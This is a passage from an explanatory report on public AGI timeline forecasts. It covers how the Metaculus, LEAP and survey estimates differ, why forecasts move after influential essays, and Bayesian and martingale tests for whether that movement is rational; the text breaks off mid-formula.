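# Can Published Analysis Move Public AGI Forecasts, and What Does the Movement Reflect?

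## Who publishes AGI forecasts and what the numbers mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans do. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but since the mid-2010s websites, survey teams and individual researchers have published estimates. People use these estimates to decide which research to do, which policies are urgent and which careers to start. The estimates sometimes change by years within a few months, and a change may come soon after a widely read essay, report or scenario about AGI. The publication may have changed people's minds, but an estimate can also change because different people answered, or because the forecasters and the writer were reacting to the same news. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing something about where the estimates come from.

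### Who makes the forecasts

Public forecasts come from forecasting platforms, prediction markets, surveys and panels, and named individuals or research groups.

Metaculus is the most important platform for this report. Anyone can join, enter a forecast and revise it at any time, and the site combines the forecasts into a single "community prediction" that gives recent ones more weight. Barnett (2020) opened its main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on 23 August 2020. The question is still open, has about 1,900 forecasters and closes on 24 December 2199. In early December 2026 the community prediction was 15 April 2030, almost the same as in February 2025, although it had moved to 2033 in between.

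Metaculus users get a better score for being right. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes a system that rewards accuracy and tracks each user's performance. This works well for an election, where the answer comes within months, but the answer to the AGI question may be decades away, so the score is a weaker reason to keep a forecast up to date. Forecasters also no longer have to be human. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reported that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, though researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to less traditional ones.

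On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts whose value depends on what happens, and they profit by being right before others. The price can change with every trade. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a play-money copy of the Metaculus question, with the same criteria. In April 2026 it showed an expected date of 2036, but this is weak evidence because the market had only 23 traders and used no real money. Real money gives traders a stronger incentive, though they may have to wait years to collect.

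Surveys go to people chosen for their expertise. The longest-running one is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts sends to researchers who have published at top AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 people answered in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, so the rounds cannot have consisted of the same people. Nobody scores the answers, so respondents gain little by being right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

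The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) differs from an ordinary survey because it polls the same people repeatedly, in this case every month. Respondents include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Many of the questions concern the next year or two, so panellists eventually learn how accurate they were. Todd (2026) checked his own panel forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He also called his forecasts "rushed", which suggests that an expert's answer in a monthly survey may not reflect much thought.

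Individuals and small research groups publish on their own schedule. The AI Futures Project, whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, is among the most regular. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) said they tentatively planned to revise their forecasts every quarter. By contrast, FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which charts how researchers' forecasts have changed since 2023, notes that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and those who do generally don't update them. Forecasters who publish can build a reputation by being accurate, but a striking forecast can also bring them readers and influence long before anyone knows whether it was right.

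### One belief, several numbers

A person's view of when AGI will arrive, usually called their timeline, is a probability distribution that gives some chance to each coming year and some to AGI never arriving. News reports reduce this to a single year. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A forecaster can also give the probability of AGI by a fixed year, such as 2030.

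These summaries can conflict, and the same change of mind affects them differently. The invented forecaster below starts with the distribution in the first column and revises it in one of two ways.

| | At first | 6 points move from 2027 to after 2050 | 5 points move from 2028 to 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 16% | 11% |
| 2029 | 12% | 12% | 17% |
| 2030 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
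| 2031 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2032 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2033 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2034–2050 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| After 2050, or never | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Mode | 2028 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Median | 2031 | 2033 | 2031 |
| AGI by end of 2030 | 46% | 40% | 46% |

In the middle column, the forecaster has become a little more doubtful. The median moves by two years and the mode stays the same. In the last column, only the mode moves, by one year.

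The median is sensitive because the cumulative probability of AGI rises fairly slowly around it. F(t) is the probability of AGI by date t, and f(t) is the probability per year around that date. The median m is the date at which F(m) = 50%. If the forecaster lowers F near m by a small amount d, the median moves later by roughly d / f(m). In the table, d is 6 points and f is about 4 points a year, so the median moves about a year and a half later, or two years in whole calendar years.

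The same arithmetic applies to real forecasts. In February 2025 the Metaculus community put a 25% chance on AGI by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. The 25 percentage points just before the median covered three and a half years, and the 25 just after it covered eight. If we assume for simplicity that the probability was spread evenly within each period, a 10-point drop in the probability of AGI by April 2030 would have moved the median about three years later, while a 10-point rise would have moved it less than a year and a half earlier. The size of a shift in the median is therefore a poor guide to how much forecasters have changed their minds, especially when comparing a shift to a later date with a shift to an earlier one.

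Confusing a forecast's mode with its median can exaggerate how much the forecast has changed. The scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes AI reaching superhuman ability in 2027. A note added later explains that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the Washington Post compared that mode with Kokotajlo's newer median. His median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years. Measuring from the 2027 mode overstates that change by a year.

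Even Kokotajlo's median gives little indication of how unsure he is. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) examines Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of reaching the milestone by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard "four years" would take it to mean between three and five, when the forecast allowed for AI reaching the milestone next year or 24 years from now.

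Manifold's expected date, by contrast, is a mean, which a small chance of AGI arriving very late can pull well past the median. This may explain part of the gap between Manifold's 2036 and the Metaculus date.

### What each forecast counts as AGI

Forecasts also differ in the event they describe. The criteria for the Metaculus question, as Manifold reproduces them, appear below beside those from the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is the source for LEAP's criteria and results.

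| | Metaculus general AI question | LEAP, eighth wave |
|---|---|---|
| Mental abilities | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio; score at least 75% on every task and 90% on average in a broad question-and-answer dataset; solve 90% of interview-level problems in a coding benchmark at the first attempt | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks |
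| Physical abilities | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions | None |
| Cost and availability | No limit on cost; public demonstration or description is enough | Commercially available, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
| Who decides | A direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote of the question's author and two AI experts | More than half of LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists |
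| Latest reading | 15 April 2030 (early December 2026) | Experts: 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050. Superforecasters: 80%; if so, 2047 (April–May 2026) |

In an adversarial Turing test, skilled judges try to tell the machine from a human. The Decoder's older account of the Metaculus question, written when the forecast was October 2031, mentions the same two-hour test and a similar assembly task. The question's criteria therefore seem to have stayed much the same while the forecast date changed.

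A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. A single costly system could pass the Metaculus tests but be unable to replace an accountant. An AI that outperforms most accountants and lawyers at a reasonable price would satisfy LEAP's definition even if it could not build the model car. Some people doubt that meeting the Metaculus criteria would amount to AGI. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the chance at 76% that the system that settles the Metaculus question will fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI. Only seven people had traded, again with play money.

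The panel's median date of 2050 needs adjusting before it can be compared with a Metaculus date, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which experts thought 80% likely. Suppose a panellist gave the median answers, which were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. This panellist's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057. The real panel may not include such a person, but the example shows that "experts expect AGI by 2050" oversimplifies the forecast.

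Answers to LEAP's question are also forecasts of what a majority of panellists will one day agree on. That kind of wording has caused confusion before. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's report presented an earlier result as a plain probability, when panellists had estimated how many of their fellow panellists would say that AI in 2030 most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The institute corrected the text to say that the average expert thought 23% of them would.

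The roughly twenty-year gap between the Metaculus date and the panel's does not measure disagreement about AI, because the questions differ, one median is conditional, different people answered, and the readings are more than six months apart.

Two Metaculus questions allow a cleaner comparison because the platform and month are the same. The question on "weakly general" AI, open since January 2020, has easier criteria, such as solving the mathematics section of a college entrance exam and exploring all the rooms of an old video game. In October 2025 its median forecast was August 2027, and the harder question's was October 2033. The two questions had about the same number of forecasters, and probably many of the same people, so most of the six-year gap must come from the criteria.

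Wording alone can produce a much larger gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers in the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. It is hard to see why machines that outperform people at every task would need another 69 years to be able to do all their jobs, so the respondents were probably reacting to the phrasing as well as to the prospect.

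The AI Futures Project avoids the term AGI and forecasts narrower milestones. In the group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They gave a probability between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI, would arrive before 2028.

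### Why a published date moves

The events around that forecast show how hard it is to tell why a forecast changed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had just estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest single reason for their new dates. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many others were also revising their forecasts within days. He thought many of the revisions were months overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their faster pace. The list of "key factors" on the Metaculus question soon included the AI Futures Project's post, labelled as hastening AGI. Another entry reads "The Act of forecasting changes the forecast itself".

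When a forecast moves after a piece of writing like this appears, there are six possible causes, and more than one can be at work:

- There was new evidence, such as a test result, and forecasters would have responded to it without the essay.
- The essay made a persuasive argument, which led readers to draw a different conclusion from facts they already had.
- Different people answered. Newcomers with earlier dates can pull a group's median forward while every existing member stands still.
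- The method of combining answers changed the result, for example by giving more weight to the people who had updated most recently.
- Time passed without AGI, an effect known as calendar drift. If 2027 ends without AGI, the first forecaster in the table has to spread that year's 10% over the later years, and the median slips from 2031 to 2032 with no other news.
- Forecasters engaged in strategic reporting: they stated something other than their belief because of its effect on their reputation, their income or other people.

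Even a forecaster who explains a change in public may find it hard to separate the influence of an argument from that of events. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028. He mainly credited an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He added that the argument probably convinced him because events, including a slowdown in the gains from pretraining (the first stage of building a language model), had already shaped his intuitions.

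## How reading an analysis can change a forecast, for good reasons and bad

Kokotajlo's trouble separating an argument from events is common, because an essay can combine new data with an argument from facts its readers already knew. Readers also learn that the author believes the conclusion, which is a form of testimony. The data, the argument and the testimony can each be a good reason to change a forecast, but not by the same amount, and readers can easily count the same evidence twice.

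### Data, argument and testimony

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 40% means odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast.

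A hypothetical reader gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, then reads an essay predicting that it will. The essay reports a new test result that is twice as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't, so the reader's odds double from 0.67 to 1.33, and the probability rises to 57%.

The author's belief is evidence too, but its strength depends on how likely the author was to reach the same conclusion if it were false. Someone who has predicted early AGI for years would probably do so again whether or not it was coming. If the chance of such an essay is 60% when AGI is coming by 2030 and 50% when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and a reader who starts at 40% should move only to 44%. For a long-standing sceptic, the chances might be 15% and 5%, which gives a ratio of 3 and should move the same reader to 67%.

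A simpler method uses the author's stated probability directly. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a 2022 forum essay, suggested that people with no earlier evidence about a claim should multiply their own odds by the other person's. If the author puts the chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, a reader at 40% moves to 73%. This method treats 50% as the starting point for someone who knows nothing, so two people who both say 40% would each have to drop to 31% on hearing that they agree. It's not clear why 50% should be the starting point for a question like AGI by 2030.

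Another commenter under the essay warned that people who hear a date along with technical reasons for it may think they are weighing the reasons when they are deferring to the speaker. One check is to imagine a stranger giving the same reasons. The commenter also pointed out that arguments pass through filters before they reach anyone, and asked whether the speaker would have passed on the counterarguments. A reader who mostly follows people expecting AGI soon will come across plausible arguments for that view whether or not it is right, so finding another one is weak evidence for it.

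### Why an argument alone can change a forecast

Arguments also pose a puzzle for standard probability theory, which implies that an argument that adds no new facts should never change an ideal reasoner's mind.

A pure argument, one that adds no new facts, would not change a perfect Bayesian's forecast. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the reason with an example about π. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Because this is a mathematical fact, it follows logically from anything, including "1 + 1 = 2". The laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. A reader who met it would already have drawn every inference from the known facts, so the argument's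 likelihood ratio would be 1 and a forecast of 40% would stay at 40%.

Facts that the reader already knows cause a related problem. *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (Eells) gives the standard definition: evidence E supports a theory T if P(T | E), the probability of T given E, is higher than P(T). P(T | E) is P(T and E) / P(E), so if the reader is already certain of E, P(E) is 1 and P(T | E) equals P(T). Under this definition, a benchmark score that everyone saw last month could not support any theory, even if an essay has only now shown what the score implies.

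People sometimes change a forecast without learning any new facts, and they can be right to. For example, a reader might know that AI can complete tasks that take a person one working day, and that this length has been doubling every four months. The reader also thinks that AI able to complete year-long projects would amount to AGI, and has vaguely assumed that this is ten years away. The reader then reads in an essay that a working year is about 250 days, which is eight doublings, or 32 months, from now. The reader would be right to reconsider. Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2028, which he credited mainly to an argument, may have been partly this kind of change.

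We can explain such changes only if we drop the assumption that people see every consequence of what they know. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950, and Garrabrant and colleagues credit him with an early proposal for looser rules of consistency for limited reasoners. Good later wrote of "dynamic" probabilities, which change through thinking alone, as a chess player's view of a position does during analysis. On this view, the reader's ten-year guess was unfinished rather than irrational, and the essay supplied some of the missing reasoning. But a bad argument can change a dynamic probability as easily as a good one, so the reader can't use this idea alone to decide how much to change the forecast.

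In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more specific change, which relaxes the rule about implications until the person knows that the implication holds. Suppose a reader gives 60% to an essay's premises taken together and 40% to AGI by 2030. If the premises imply AGI by 2030, these numbers are inconsistent, but on Hacking's approach the reader does nothing wrong before seeing the connection. After seeing it, the reader has to raise the forecast to 60%, cut confidence in the premises to 40%, or settle somewhere between, and any of these would restore consistency. This is one reason the same valid argument can persuade one reader that AGI is close and another that the premises were too optimistic.

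Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, took a similar approach to old evidence. A reader who already knows the benchmark score can still learn that a theory accounts for it, and this discovery can raise their confidence in the theory. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), Eells later found flaws in both Garber's and Hacking's solutions.

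Neither solution settles what probability to give a claim before anyone has worked out the connection. Logical induction tries to do this by treating a reasoner's probabilities as market prices for shares that pay $1 if a claim is true. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and traders try to profit from any patterns the prices don't reflect. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently makes unlimited profits while risking only limited losses. For distant digits of π that nobody can predict efficiently, such a reasoner learns to give each possible digit about 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm meeting this requirement exists.

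A logical inductor can learn to trust a reliable source before checking each new claim. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, in their telling, started believing Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of the earlier ones. A reader could similarly trust an essayist whose earlier arguments held up. But nobody has a record of correctly predicting when AGI will arrive, so the trust has to come from shorter-range predictions, which may require different skills.

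Under the martingale rule, a rational forecaster can't predict which direction their forecast will move next. The theory also applies this rule to further thinking, not just to new observations. A reader who expects an essay to leave them with an earlier AGI date should therefore already have moved their forecast some of the way there.

A forecaster can pass this test and still reason badly. Suppose they give AGI by 2030 a 50% chance and expect that more thinking will make them certain of the wrong answer. They are then equally likely to end up at 0% or 100%, so the average of their expected future beliefs is still 50%. Garrabrant and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to motivate a separate result about self-trust. Roughly, a logical inductor that learned it would later give a claim more than 70% would give it at least 70% now. A reader who suspects that any well-written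 essay would persuade them, true or not, can't trust their later beliefs in this way, so they have a reason to hold back from changing their forecast.

None of this gives the reader of a timelines report a number. The guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also say it is unclear whether logical inductors make use of old evidence, which is what readers of an essay about familiar data are meant to do.

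### Many forecasters, few independent opinions

Testimony becomes harder to judge when it comes from many people. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that probably only a small fraction of those who state a timeline have formed an independent view. People may then be counting each other's dates as separate evidence when all of it comes from about ten people.

The essay came with a survey asking whom people defer to. The 91 people who answered in October 2022 most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on AI timelines. Those who named themselves may have been less independent than that answer suggests. One respondent later admitted that they had probably claimed an independent view, when it owed a lot to dates from Cotra and Kokotajlo that had reached them through other people.

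Double counting can move a forecast too far. The reader in the earlier example, who starts at 40%, should move to 44% after reading a report that deserves a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If four other forecasters then repeat the report's conclusion, having no other evidence, the reader should stay at 44%. Someone who mistakes them for independent sources will multiply the odds by 1.2 five times instead of once and end up at 62%.

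For a whole group of forecasters, the same problem reduces the value of their average. Suppose that n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and that the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. The variance of their average is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If their errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The group is therefore as accurate as a smaller group of independent forecasters, whose number is:

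effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100 / 50.5, or about 2.

| Forecasters | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Adding forecasters to a large group hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. Forecasters' errors can also be correlated without a shared report, since people who have never met may all rely on the same misleading benchmark.

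The formula depends on the correlation between forecasters' errors. Agreement alone doesn't show that errors are correlated, because a hundred people may each have found the right answer independently. Nobody can measure this correlation for AGI dates until we know when AGI arrives, so the figure of 0.5 is only an illustration. Still, if 100 forecasters revise their dates after reading one report, their revisions may contain little more evidence than the report itself.

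Double counting can also make a group stop learning, in what economists call an information cascade. Suppose forecasters take turns announcing whether they expect AGI "early" or "late". Both are equally likely at the start, and each forecaster has one private clue, which is right two times out of three. The first two clues point to "early", and both forecasters say so. The third forecaster's clue points to "late", but the two announcements outweigh it, making the odds 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1, in favour of "early". The third forecaster therefore says "early" too. Everyone after that does the same, whatever their own clues suggest, so a hundred forecasters can agree on the basis of only two clues.

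Everyone in this example is trying to be right, and nobody copies others to protect a reputation. But if forecasters follow their own clue whenever the rest of the evidence is balanced, the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If they pooled all 100 clues, a majority would point to the wrong answer less than one time in a thousand.

Asking for probabilities helps because it lets the others infer the third forecaster's clue. Two "early" clues alone would justify 80%, so if the third forecaster said 67%, the others could work out that the third clue pointed the other way. Metaculus asks for probabilities, but someone who sees only the combined community prediction can't recover the separate clues behind it.

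A cascade can also settle on the right answer. Another commenter under the essay recalled asking over a dozen people in 2018 why they thought AI would soon pass a certain threshold. They said smart people they trusted had told them. The commenter asked a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis was right within about a year, and so were the people who believed him, but their agreement added little evidence beyond his own forecast.

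Deferring to someone better informed is often sensible for a person with little time. But someone who adopts an expert's date without the reasoning can't tell how later news should change it, and may have to wait for the expert to update. If many people do this, one expert's revision can move many forecasts at once.

The essay recommends saying whom you are deferring to. In a note under *Broad Timelines*, one forecaster describes another approach: to avoid "deference cascades", they usually state probabilities closer to what they would believe without deferring to others. Deferring would make their distribution wider, with a later median but also a higher chance of AGI very soon. This approach gives other people more independent evidence, but the published forecast isn't quite what the forecaster believes.

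### Vivid scenarios and irrelevant details

A scenario can also change a forecast just by being vivid. AGI by 2030 is at least as likely as AGI by 2030 through a named company automating its own research, because the first includes the second. But people often judge the more detailed version to be more likely, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, even to professional forecasters. In July 1982, psychologists tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension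 and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

These forecasters' answers are partly defensible. The two groups contained different people, so nobody gave contradictory answers. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a plausible route to a crisis that the others had overlooked. Since people can't think of every possibility, that is a good reason to give a higher number, and perhaps the other group's estimate was simply too low.

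This defence doesn't work when the same people answer both questions. In another experiment, 147 students estimated what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second group of men is part of the first, yet 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. The error rate fell to 31% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. It fell to 25% when the question asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes.

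Readers of an AGI scenario such as *AI 2027* can avoid overestimating its likelihood by putting a probability on each step. Five steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, have only a 33% chance of all happening. AGI is more likely than the full scenario, because it could also come about by routes the scenario leaves out. A scenario can help readers notice a possibility, but its level of detail is a poor guide to how likely the outcome is.

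Some details in an essay have no bearing on the forecast at all, such as what a researcher's office looks like. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, tested whether people ignore irrelevant details when they know that they are irrelevant. They recruited 379 participants at the University of Siena and randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the same problem:

- In the "Story" version, participants read about thefts in a small town and had to judge which of two suspects was guilty. Some clues pointed to one suspect, while others mentioned neither.
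- The "Story No Info" version was the same, except that a message saying there was no new clue replaced each irrelevant one.
- In the "Urn" version, participants judged which of two urns a series of coloured balls had come from. White balls were equally common in both urns and took the place of the irrelevant clues.

Participants stated a probability at the start and again after each of ten clues, and earned more for accuracy. They knew that each clue had a 45% chance of pointing to the true culprit, a 30% chance of pointing to the other suspect and a 25% chance of being irrelevant. A clue against a suspect therefore had a likelihood ratio of 45/30, or 1.5, which should move someone from 50% to 60%. An irrelevant clue had a ratio of 1 and should not have changed the probability they stated.

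| After an irrelevant clue, white ball or "no new clue" message | Story | Urn | Story No Info |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often participants changed their answer | 76% | 64% | 62% |
| Average distance from the correct answer, in percentage points | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| Share of participants who typically went back towards 50% | 45% | 31% | 11% |

Irrelevant clues moved people's estimates back towards 50%, as though part of the earlier evidence had stopped counting. The story setting alone didn't cause this, since participants who got the "no new clue" message did best. White balls had some of the same effect, but it was stronger for clues in a story, especially among people who were already fairly sure.

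Albertazzi and colleagues then simulated how much the irrelevant details would delay a decision. Someone who waits to be 90% sure before acting would typically need 41 clues with those details shown and 29 without them. At 95%, the numbers were 78 and 45.

The experiment was much more controlled than reading an essay about AGI. There were only two possible answers, so 50% was an obvious fallback, whereas a forecaster choosing a year has no such midpoint. The irrelevant clues were deliberately neutral, while an essayist usually picks details that fit the story. Albertazzi and colleagues don't know why people reacted as they did. One possibility they raise is that participants tried to guess why someone had shown them the clue.

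If the result carries over to questions such as whether AGI will arrive by 2030, irrelevant detail would raise low forecasts and lower high ones. A sceptic at 10% would move up, which could look like persuasion, while a reader at 80% would move down, even if the essay argued that AGI was close.

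## Statistical tests for rational movement

In the Siena experiment, Albertazzi and colleagues could tell that irrelevant details were swaying people because the researchers knew the correct probability at every step. Nobody knows the correct probability of AGI by 2030, but we can still test whether a forecaster's probabilities change the way a rational person's would, even if we don't know what evidence the forecaster saw. The tests rely on the martingale rule, under which a rational forecaster's expected future probability equals their current one.

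### Why the average change should be zero

The reader who moved from 40% to 57% after seeing a test result didn't know beforehand what the result would be. Suppose a good result had a 60% chance of appearing if AGI will arrive by the end of 2030, and a 30% chance if it won't. The overall chance of a good result was therefore:

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42

A bad result would have lowered the forecast to 0.16 / 0.58, or 28%. The average of 57% and 28%, weighted by their chances of 42% and 58%, is 40%, the reader's original forecast.

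This works for any evidence. Let A be the claim, and let e stand for each of the things the forecaster might observe, exactly one of which will happen. The average future forecast is:

Σ P(e) × P(A | e) = Σ P(A and e) = P(A)

Only the average change has to be zero, so the direction of the next change can be predictable. Someone who is 95% sure that a company will release a model this month should expect a 95% chance that their forecast will rise to 100% and a 5% chance that it will fall to zero. The rise would be 5 points and the fall would be 95 points, so the average change is zero.

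### Calendar drift

The passing of time causes predictable changes of this kind. Suppose a forecaster's median date for AGI is ten years away, and they think that each year, if AGI hasn't arrived yet, it has the same chance h of arriving. Then (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.5, so h is about 6.7%.

After a year without AGI, nine years remain before the original date, and the chance of AGI by then falls from 50% to 46.4% (1 − 0.933⁹). The median is again ten years away, so it has moved one year later.

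The forecaster could have predicted this fall with 93.3% confidence, yet it obeys the martingale rule. There was also a 6.7% chance that AGI would arrive during the year and send the forecast to 100%:

0.067 × 100% + 0.933 × 46.4% = 50%

If AGI keeps failing to arrive, the forecast falls every year:

| Years without AGI | Chance of getting this far without AGI | Chance of AGI by the original date | How much later the median is |
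|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0 years |
| 1 | 93% | 46% | 1 year |
| 3 | 81% | 38% | 3 years |
| 5 | 71% | 29% | 5 years |
| 9 | 54% | 7% | 9 years |

This forecaster has a better than even chance of lowering the forecast nine years in a row without making a mistake. Over those nine years, the probability they assign to AGI arriving in the tenth year would rise from 3.6% to 6.7%. The passage of time can therefore lower one forecast and raise another even if the forecaster's view of AI stays the same.

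The median date doesn't follow the martingale rule. In this example, it has a 93.3% chance of moving one year later and a 6.7% chance of moving about nine and a half years earlier because AGI has arrived. On average, it moves about 0.3 years later. The mean date does follow the rule because it starts 14.4 years away, so AGI's arrival would move it about 14 years earlier, enough to balance the likely one-year delay.

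How fast the median moves depends on the forecaster's distribution. If a forecaster is certain AGI will arrive within 20 years and thinks every date in that period equally likely, a year without AGI moves the median only half a year later. If the forecaster thinks AGI will either come soon or prove very hard, the chance of it arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, may fall over time. In that case, a year without AGI moves the median by more than a year. A median that keeps moving later is therefore weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind or reasoned badly.

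### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the martingale rule into a practical test. If people keep changing their minds for good reasons, they must be learning something, so on average they should also become more certain. The test compares two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability.
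- Uncertainty reduction is the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and falls to zero when p is 0% or 100%.

For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction. To see why, take a single change from p to q. Subtracting the uncertainty reduction from the movement gives the excess movement, which simplifies:

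(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Under the martingale rule, the average value of q is p, so the right-hand side is zero on average. Its sum over any number of changes is therefore also zero on average.

Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 goes from 0.30 to 0.45, 0.35 and then 0.50:

| Forecast | Change | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | | | 0.2100 |
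| 0.45 | +0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 |
| 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.2275 |
| 0.50 | +0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.2500 |

The movement across the forecaster's three revisions is 0.055. Uncertainty rose from 0.21 to 0.25, so the uncertainty reduction is −0.04, and the excess movement is 0.055 − (−0.04) = 0.095.

A single path with more movement than initial uncertainty doesn't show that a forecaster is irrational, because rational forecasters often have such paths. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone forecasting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. The forecast starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, it falls to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The two results of the first toss are equally likely, so the average movement is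 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

A single path can suggest that a forecaster is irrational only if it is extreme. A rational forecaster who starts at 30% should have an average total movement of 0.21 by the time they learn the answer. Movement can't be negative, so it can exceed 0.21 / 0.05, or 4.2, in at most 5% of cases. To reach that level, the forecaster would have to switch between 30% and 45% nearly 190 times. Augenblick and Rabin also prove tighter limits. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, they lower the threshold from 5 to 2.69, and they think the true figure is closer to 1.3. But no single path can show that a forecaster moved too little, since a rational person may drift slowly towards certainty while an unlikely event fails to happen.

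Averaging over many questions makes the test much more powerful, because a rational forecaster's positive and negative excesses tend to cancel out. The test statistic is:

Z = √n × average excess movement / standard deviation of the excess

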